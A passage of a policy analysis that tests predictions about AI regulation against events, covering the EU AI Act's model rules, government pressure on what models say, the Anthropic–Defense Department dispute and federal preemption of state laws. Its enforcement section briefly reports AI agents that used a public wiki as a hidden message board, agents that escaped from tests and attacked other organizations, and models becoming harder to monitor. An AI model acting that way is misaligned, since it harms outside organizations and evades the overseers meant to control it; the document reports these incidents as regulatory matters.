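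The prediction that a fixed threshold would cover a growing number of models has partly come true in the EU, where the 10^25 FLOP threshold now covers many models well behind the frontier, though not startups in general. Midha's version of the prediction was about SB 1047, which was vetoed, and Sacks's was about a draft that Congress has not passed, so neither can be checked against results. The arithmetic supports Sacks's compute figure but not his claim about how many companies would face the main duties.

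Predictions of mission creep by the agencies themselves have not come true so far either. No state body has gained powers over developers beyond those its law gave it, though New York's office has yet to start work. CAISI would be an exception if its voluntary tests turned out to have led to the export order.

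## Predictions about the EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator more power over frontier developers than any American AI law in force. The European Commission can fine a developer, restrict a model or order its recall. Executives and politicians were predicting the effects of these rules in 2023, when the Act was still a draft, so some claims have had more than three years to come true. But the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026.

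### Two tiers of duty and a voluntary code

The lower tier covers every general-purpose model. The Commission's working definition is a model that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). The developer of such a model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

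The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure, poses this risk. Developers of upper-tier models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of such harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

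An open-source exemption frees developers who publish their weights from the documentation duties, but they must still provide a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that it therefore excludes frontier models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also deny it to models whose licenses restrict who may use them. Meta's Llama license does this by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

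The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC).

According to the same notice, 13 independent experts wrote the Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The code explains how developers can meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the upper tier. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the duties began.

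### The predictions

| Date | Who | Claim | Feared result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The company would try to comply, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't | Companies leave |
| June 2023 | More than 150 executives, from firms including Airbus, Renault and Siemens | Innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw | Companies leave; European developers fail |
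| October and November 2023 | Mistral | Rules on models would favor big companies and could kill Mistral | European developers fail |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | Untested legal rules on models would hold back European AI | European developers fail |
| July 2024 | Meta | Its next models would not come to the EU, because regulation there was unpredictable | Models withheld |
| July 2025 | Meta | The code went beyond the Act and would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe | Models withheld; the code becomes compulsory |
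| July 2025 | More than 40 European executives | The EU should stop the clock for two years to protect its competitiveness | European developers fail |
| 2023 to 2025 | Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying | Technology companies would get the rules weakened | Rules hollowed out |

The 2023 claims were about drafts of the Act. Altman worried that the Act might classify ChatGPT as a high-risk system, which the final text does not do. The executives' letter was a response to the version the European Parliament had adopted two weeks earlier, which would have required risk management and testing for all foundation models, however small. The final Act applies the heaviest duties only to the upper tier of models.

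In their paper, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first, though penalties could follow if companies broke the codes. Lawmakers instead put the duties into the Act and left the code voluntary.

### Whether companies left

Altman's remark was conditional, and he withdrew it within two days, writing that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company opened a Dublin office that autumn and signed the code in 2025.

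Most of the leading Western developers also signed. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. The European Commission's current list, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

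Some companies signed the code despite objecting to the rules. Google said when it signed that the Act and the code risked slowing AI development in Europe, and xAI called parts of them "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Both continued to sell their models in the EU. Meta also stayed. Vegvari (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* that the company launched its personal agent, Muse, in the EU on 7 December 2026, after launching it in the United States and Canada.

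The prediction that companies would leave the EU has not come true so far. No major model developer has withdrawn and blamed the Act. The executives' version of the prediction is harder to check than Altman's, because nobody counts the startups that would have opened in Paris or Berlin but chose San Francisco instead.

### Which models Europeans had to wait for

Europeans have often had to wait for new AI products, and a few never arrived. The companies and regulators involved mostly gave other laws as the reason.

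| Product | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for most of April 2023 | Privacy law |
| Google's Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide release | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, months after the US | Competition law |
| Meta AI | Postponed in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | Privacy law |
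| Llama models that process images | License withholds them from people and companies based in the EU, from September 2024 | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment |
| OpenAI's Sora | Reached the EU in February 2025, about eleven weeks after the US | No particular law |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Off for everyone from 12 June to 1 July 2026 | US export controls |

Meta's decision to withhold some Llama models from Europe is the best candidate for an effect of the AI Act, but Axios reported in July 2024 that the company's difficulty was with privacy law, which limited its use of Europeans' posts for training. Meta's choices fit that explanation. The first image models it withheld had 11 billion and 90 billion parameters, yet it let Europeans download Llama 3.1 405B, a larger text model well above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. If the Act's rules for models above that threshold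 had been the problem, Meta would have been more likely to withhold the 405B model.

Six of the seven cases also began before the duties on models took effect. Companies may still have been cautious because they knew the Act was coming, and those that complained vaguely about regulation could have meant the Act as well. Sora's delay could have had several causes, including limited computing power.

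The exception on dates is the US directive on Fable and Mythos, which cut off everyone, including Europeans. It took effect before the Commission had the power to restrict a model, so the US government rather than the EU caused the outage in Europe.

The verdict on this group is "borne out by another route". Critics were right that Europeans would go without some models, but Europeans would probably have waited for most of these even if the AI Act had not covered general-purpose models. Privacy law may soon be less of an obstacle. In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

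### Whether European developers failed

Mistral made the most specific prediction. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it, warned in 2023 that the Act could kill Mistral. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that a law about product safety should regulate applications and not the models they are built on.

Mistral survived, and in September 2025, a month after the duties began, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led an investment that valued it at €11.7 billion. In July, Mensch had signed the executives' call for a pause, but Mistral then signed the code. Smaller European developers, including Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and Pleias, also signed it.

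Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best hope for a frontier developer, fits the prediction better because it stopped trying to compete with the biggest language models in 2024. But that was a year before any duties applied, and its founder said the company changed course because having a European language model was not enough of a business.

The prediction that the rules would ruin European developers has not come true so far, though Mistral might have grown faster without them. Europe is still behind the United States and China at the frontier, but it was also behind in 2023, mainly because its companies had much less money and computing power, so the gap is poor evidence of the Act's effects.

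### Whether the code binds companies that refused it

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's voluntary code because it contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". His objection makes sense only if a voluntary code can impose duties in practice. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer had predicted that official guidance in the United States would become binding in this way, and the EU's code is a good test of their prediction because the companies that refused to sign it are publicly known.

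Signing the code is formally optional. The European Commission presents it as one way to show compliance with the Act and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it meets the same legal duties. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta must do it for everything the code covers.

But the code strongly influences what counts as adequate. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that non-signers compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warned them to expect more requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, concludes from the requests that the Commission's AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be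 "complying with its three chapters another way". If Mätzler is right, a company that refuses to sign still has to do roughly what the code describes.

Under the AI Act, a developer that hasn't signed the code of practice could argue that a quite different safety method meets its legal duty, and the Commission would have to judge that method against the Act. Nobody knows whether this argument would succeed, because the Commission has not brought a case against a company for departing from the code.

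The Act as passed in 2024 also let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, which was the most obvious way to make a voluntary code compulsory. The Commission did not use this power. Along with the AI Board, which represents the member states, it confirmed only that the code was adequate.

The prediction that the code would become compulsory has partly come true. The code is a benchmark that companies cannot safely ignore, but Meta refused to sign it and has so far faced no publicly visible consequences. Part of this was predictable from the Act itself, since the underlying duties were always mandatory.

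### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models and order a developer to reduce risks. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

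The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described two sets of requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright, including those that had not published a training data summary.

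Virkkunen said some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Companies that cooperated early may therefore have avoided formal requests, a mild form of the informal pressure that American critics feared.

The Commission's language became tougher in September. OpenAI had admitted that its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and it filed an incident report with the Commission. Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) notes that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived, although the Act requires such reports "without undue delay". On 11 September Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but advises companies that build on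 these models to plan for one.

In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organizations. This was a step short of a formal investigation, although Euronews, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and other outlets called it an investigation. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked in a further round of questions how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

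Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission does not appear to have used the Act to fine a developer of a general-purpose model, or to restrict or recall a model.

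The Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers agents that escape during a test. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could still show a failure to assess risk. California had a similar problem because SB 53's list of reportable incidents did not cover the Hugging Face attack. If the Commission loses this argument, Europe's strictest duties will not apply to the best-known accidents of 2026.

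### Whether the rules tightened step by step

Mensch was right that a product-safety law had come to cover models. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared and before the Act passed. Since the Act passed, the duties on these models have stayed much the same, and the Commission has not used its power to lower the compute threshold.

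The AI Office's responsibilities have grown. According to the European Commission, it enforces the rules for AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI inside very large platforms and search engines, largely as the Commission proposed in November 2025. Legislators also added a ban, applying from December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has little to do with frontier models or with the reasons executives gave for opposing the Act.

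The predicted step-by-step tightening of model developers' duties has not happened so far. A lower threshold or a requirement for approval before release would count as tightening, but formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic would not, because they would use existing powers.

### The omnibus and the prediction that the rules would be hollowed out

Corporate Europe Observatory warned in November 2023 that technology companies were lobbying to keep foundation models out of the Act. In April 2025, it and the German group LobbyControl complained that model developers had enjoyed privileged access to the drafting of the code. Both groups feared that exceptions and delays would leave a law with little effect, the opposite of what the executives feared.

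In July 2025, when the executives asked for their two-year pause, Regnier answered that there would be no stopping the clock and no grace period. Four months later the Commission proposed delaying part of the Act. The delay was part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's privacy, data and AI laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an effort to cut compliance costs. Parliament approved the AI amendments in June 2026, and they entered into force on 27 July, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

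The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models: duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models: enforcement | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems used on their own | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
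| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The executives had wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models too, but the omnibus delayed only the rules for most high-risk systems, by sixteen months. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the omnibus also simplified some obligations for smaller organizations.

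People who wanted a weaker law were not satisfied. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said the EU had only gained time. Stan (2026) found in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry thought the EU's deregulation was too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

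Lobbying probably contributed to the delay, though it is hard to say how much. The official case for the omnibus relied heavily on competitiveness, the same argument executives had been making since 2023. But the Commission also cited delays in the technical standards that companies needed for compliance.

A law can also become weak because nobody enforces it. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strong enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. Uuk summarizes a November open letter complaining that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU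 has little ability to verify.

Enforcement is also under political pressure. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a competition law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through Parliament, instead urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively and complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

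The prediction that lobbying would severely weaken the Act has partly come true. Companies won a long delay to the rules for high-risk systems, but the duties on general-purpose models were unchanged and took effect on time. The year without enforcement and the extra time for older models were also lenient, but both were in the Act from the start. Whether the model rules are weak in practice depends on how the Commission handles its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics of lobbying would have a much stronger case if the Commission dropped both without testing how far the research exemption goes.

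## Safety rules and government control of what models say

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the largest models must guard against harmful manipulation as well as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Some critics of AI laws fear categories like manipulation because they concern what a model says. They predict that a government with the power to test models for danger will come to treat false, offensive or disloyal answers as dangerous, and will then use that power to change them.

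### From dangerous abilities to dangerous opinions

On 2 February 2024, twenty attorneys general objected to Biden's Executive Order 14110. They feared that officials would use it to censor AI answers in the name of fighting disinformation. Four days later, the House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government held a hearing whose record includes the order. Lukianoff (2024), who runs the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), warned in his testimony that a "regulatory panic" could let a few Americans decide "what speech, ideas, and even questions are permitted" in the name of safety or alignment. Thierer quoted the warning that week in R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government*, and argued that the law should punish harmful speech afterwards instead of restraining it in advance.

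Biden's order gave these critics some support by defining red-teaming as a search for flaws such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs", a phrase that could cover a lot of ordinary speech. But officials could not use the order to make a company change a model's answers, so censorship would have required a further decision by someone else.

California's bills gave critics less basis for claiming that safety rules would lead to government control of speech. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 defined danger by deaths, injuries and damage, and both excluded harm from information that people could already find elsewhere. Their opponents wrote mostly about liability, cost and open models. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that American AI would not be "co-opted into a tool for authoritarian censorship". His complaint about misinformation rules, however, concerned the EU's law on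 online platforms, not the AI Act.

Critics also cited the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as a precedent. A Senate Commerce Committee document says that Congress created the agency with support from both parties to protect national security, that the Biden administration turned it into an "unaccountable censorship agency", and that legislators should remember this before they create agencies for AI. The agency had passed reports of false election posts to social media companies, which then decided what to remove. Missouri and other plaintiffs sued federal officials over contacts of this kind, but in 2024 the Supreme Court found that they had no standing, so it did not decide whether the officials had censored anyone. Still, the episode shows that a security agency can end up dealing with speech.

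The most complete version of the prediction came in May 2026, when the White House was considering whether to review new models before release. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Loesel (2026) argued that a company earns nothing from a model while it waits for approval, so it will concede a lot to get approved. In Loesel's account, officials might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons. A later administration could ask the company to show that its model "doesn't produce outputs we consider harmful", or to explain why the model's answers conflict with federal policy.

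Loesel's example is China, which made platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and required security assessments of public chatbots in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied that a model reflected "core socialist values". This shows how useful a release review can be to a censor, but it is a poor example of a slippery slope, because China's 2023 rules demanded those values from the start and the government had already censored the internet for decades. An American administration would have to add the political test later and get it past the courts.

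### What the First Amendment protects

Whether courts would stop the government from controlling what models say depends on whether a model's answers count as speech. Coleman (2026), in slides for Kentucky legislators, argues that the First Amendment protects people who build AI tools, speak through them or listen to them. Courts have rarely considered the question. A Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide, and in May 2025 the judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the issue, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on it in any other case.

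Mandatory safety reports raise a different question, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts more readily uphold laws that make a business state plain facts than laws that make it give opinions. Coleman cites *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court blocked a California rule requiring online services to assess whether they might expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the state was making companies judge lawful content on its behalf.

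SB 53's reports cover catastrophic risk rather than lawful content, which makes them easier to defend. They are not purely factual, though, because they include both facts, such as whether a model can write working attack code, and estimates that depend partly on judgment, such as how likely somebody is to misuse it. No court appears to have decided whether SB 53 compels speech.

If the First Amendment protects a model's answers, government control of what models say, the last step that slippery-slope claims predict, would usually be illegal. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. A company would still have to be willing to sue, and the government has much more freedom when it is the customer.

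### Purchasing rules and letters from attorneys general

Since 2025, officials have made several real attempts to influence AI models or the terms on which companies supply them.

| Attempt | What officials wanted | Power they used or cited |
|---|---|---|
| "Woke AI" order, July 2025 | Politically neutral models for federal agencies | Federal purchasing |
| Missouri inquiry, July 2025 | An explanation of how chatbots ranked presidents | State consumer-protection law |
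| Letter from dozens of attorneys general, December 2025 | Fewer flattering or delusional answers, and tests for them | Existing state laws |
| Defense Department and Anthropic, February and March 2026 | An end to contractual limits on two uses | Supply-chain security laws; a threat to use the Defense Production Act |

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that can distort answers. A vendor can help show compliance by disclosing material such as its model's standing instructions. If the vendor breaks the terms and loses the contract, it may have to pay for the model's removal.

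The order is an open attempt by a president to influence political content in AI. It relies on the government's freedom to choose what it buys, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It could still affect models sold to other customers, since a developer may find it easier to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of political bias in their models that autumn. The timing suggests the order may have prompted them, but a company with customers in both parties has its own reasons to look neutral, and neither publication shows that the order changed any model's answers.

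The administration's AI Action Plan, released the same day, comes closer to the predicted route. In it, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary risk framework, so a new president's politics changed an official account of what makes AI risky. The administration also asked CAISI, the federal testing center, to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. That September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as American models did. A body the government had set up to test for safety was now measuring political content, but it only published its results and doesn't appear to have asked an American developer to change a political answer.

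State attorneys general relied on older laws. In July 2025 Missouri's Andrew Bailey wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records on how the companies shaped their chatbots' answers and suggested they might be deceiving consumers. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so Bailey was threatening companies over political speech, even though Missouri had taken the Biden administration to the Supreme Court for pressuring social media companies. His inquiry does not appear to have led to a lawsuit.

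The December 2025 letter had a more serious purpose. Dozens of attorneys general from both parties told AI companies that chatbots had flattered vulnerable users and encouraged their delusions, in some cases before a death. They asked for safety tests before release and for outside audits, and warned that existing state laws might apply. They were treating some kinds of answer as a danger to test for, as critics had predicted officials would. But encouraging a suicidal person is very different from disagreeing with federal policy, and the laws that gave the attorneys general leverage apply to most businesses.

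### What the Defense Department wanted from Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had long used Anthropic's model Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, it told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

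The dispute was therefore mainly about what the department could do with Claude, and only indirectly about what Claude would say. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the department deployed it.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the limits. Calling the company a supply chain risk is hard to reconcile with declaring it essential to national security.

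Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense, and signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, the official whose memo had called Anthropic a hostile party emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

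Hegseth's threat is a poor example of the further stretching of the Defense Production Act that Chilson had feared. Hegseth was proposing to make a company supply something to the military, which is much closer to the act's original purpose than Biden's reporting duty was. He could have made the same threat if Biden had never signed his order, and he didn't carry it out.

### Why two courts disagreed

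Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In San Francisco, U.S. District Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair process and misused a law about sabotage by adversaries. The department's memo complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that the two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

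On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's other challenge by two votes to one. Volokh's Reason post, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reproduces the majority's reasoning on speech. The judges agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy about AI safety, but found that it had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits since its founding, and the department had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. It excluded Anthropic only when he refused the contract term.

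Both accounts of the timing can be partly right. The refusal probably triggered the exclusion, and anger at Anthropic's public stance probably made the punishment harsher. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) drew a similar distinction in March. Punishing a company for refusing to take part in something isn't automatically punishment for speech, but officials who denounce its "sanctimonious rhetoric" come close to admitting its speech was part of the reason.

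The courts also judged different measures. Lin reviewed the ban across all agencies and the order to contractors, which are hard to explain as ordinary caution by a buyer. The appeals court reviewed only the department's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 supply-chain law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Lin's decision remained in effect after that ruling. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

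The appeals court's reading of the 2018 law could matter for what models say. The law defines a supply chain risk partly as a risk that someone will "manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read this word as requiring no bad motive, so a company's actions alone can make it a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was meant for deceptive sabotage and not for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in the narrower reading.

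On the majority's reading, the department might one day also treat a model's refusal to answer certain questions as a supply chain risk. ABC News reports that the majority considered Claude's built-in restrictions, along with the contract dispute, in finding that the model could be unreliable for military operations. If the department did treat refusals as a risk, it could influence the answers of models it buys, though not directly those of models the public uses.

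No AI safety law gave Hegseth these powers. The law at issue in Lin's court dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems. Critics of AI laws had expected the government to impose safety limits and then widen them, but here it objected to a company's safety limits. The dispute does support the critics' more general fear that officials will turn a security power against a domestic company they are angry with. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined, supported Anthropic in the case.

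### Whether release reviews have carried content demands

The Center for American Progress finds it "easy to imagine" officials secretly demanding unconstitutional changes to a model's content as a condition of release, with the White House's framework for reviewing new models still unpublished. It bases this on the "woke AI" order and the administration's record of punishing critics. The left-leaning think tank and the free-market Loesel have almost the same fear about the review, though neither gives an example of such a demand.

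No public evidence shows that the federal government has demanded a change to a model's political answers. The closest known case is the export directive of June 2026, which ended after Anthropic had trained a new filter for Fable 5. Federal pressure did change what the model would answer, but about software vulnerabilities rather than politics. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests is the sort of language Lukianoff had warned about, but nobody has identified a political answer that Lutnick wanted changed.

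This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. A company that depended on officials for its next release would have good reason to keep quiet about an improper demand, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the demand had changed a model's answers. Such a demand would probably be illegal under *Vullo*, but a court cannot strike it down if nobody reveals it. Publishing the framework would at least show whether it contains any criteria about content.

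### The verdict on speech control

Critics' fear of government control over what models say has partly come true. The federal government now sets political conditions for the language models it buys, and Missouri's attorney general threatened companies over a chatbot's opinion of presidents. Both actions are narrower than critics feared. No American law or order dictates which opinions a model may express to the public, and nobody has shown that a company changed its model's political answers under pressure.

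The evidence so far does not support the prediction that safety testing would lead to government control of speech. There is no public evidence that officials used the reports under Executive Order 14110 to censor a model. Neither California, under SB 53, nor the European Commission, under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, appears to have demanded that models express different opinions. The prediction cannot be tested for SB 1047 because the bill was vetoed. Officials who tried to influence models used purchasing, consumer-protection and supply-chain powers, which they would have had without any frontier AI legislation.

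CAISI's study of DeepSeek is the main reason to keep watching this route. If the center began testing American models for their political views, and the White House used the results to decide when companies could release the models, the critics would also be right about the route.

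## Warnings that federal law would erase state oversight

Supporters of AI regulation have made a slippery-slope claim of their own about federal preemption. They predict that Congress or the president will block state AI laws while promising a national standard that never comes, leaving nobody to oversee AI companies. By early December 2026, the federal government had still not passed a standard, but the states had kept their frontier laws.

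The claim that a promised federal standard would fail to arrive depends on AI companies' incentives. State laws give the companies a reason to accept a federal law, because it could free them from dealing with many states. If Congress blocked the state laws first, the companies would already have what they wanted and could oppose any federal duties that came later. In Volokh's terms, preemption would shift political power. The fear is therefore much more convincing for a bill that only blocks state laws than for one that also imposes federal duties.

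### Who gave the warning

In 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties, hundreds of legislators, and hundreds of public interest groups opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. EPIC is a privacy organization that supports state regulation.

On 26 November 2025, a group of House members made a more specific prediction in a letter to the leaders of both chambers (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). They opposed putting a moratorium into the annual defense bill, and also opposed an executive order then under discussion, which they thought would "coerce states, by threatening federal funding, into abandoning enforcement". Because the members specified both a method and a result, their prediction is easier to check than most.

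The warnings changed in 2026, once the bills in Congress included federal duties. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of big technology companies, said that the June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A ceiling would prevent states from adding stricter requirements, which a floor allows. In July, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that the next version of the bill would block state laws immediately, but its federal system of outside checks would take years to set up.

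The predicted outcome changed from no oversight at all to oversight that arrives late or is too weak. The later claim is more plausible, but that should not count as support for the earlier one.

### The case for one national rule

The usual argument for preemption is that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. About 94% of the estimate therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

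The association's count also includes AI laws of every kind. Only California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, and those are similar enough that a company could probably write one safety framework for all three. The complaint about conflicting rules is much stronger for subjects such as hiring software, where states have taken quite different approaches.

In the legislative framework it published on 20 March 2026, the White House argued on constitutional and strategic grounds that states should not regulate AI development. It called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The White House also opposed letting states penalize developers when other people use their models to break the law, a liability that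 open-source developers had feared from SB 1047. It would still let states enforce general child-protection laws.

The interstate argument has some force for frontier models. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for California, so a California rule about training would in practice apply to the whole country, including people who can't vote in the state. This is a good reason for Congress to make the rules, but it doesn't justify blocking the states before Congress has made any.

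### Two defeats in Congress

The table shows how each attempt treated state laws and what it offered in exchange.

| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Federal duties for developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, 2025 | Ten-year ban | None | Senate removed it |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Override of most laws | None | Left out of the final bill |
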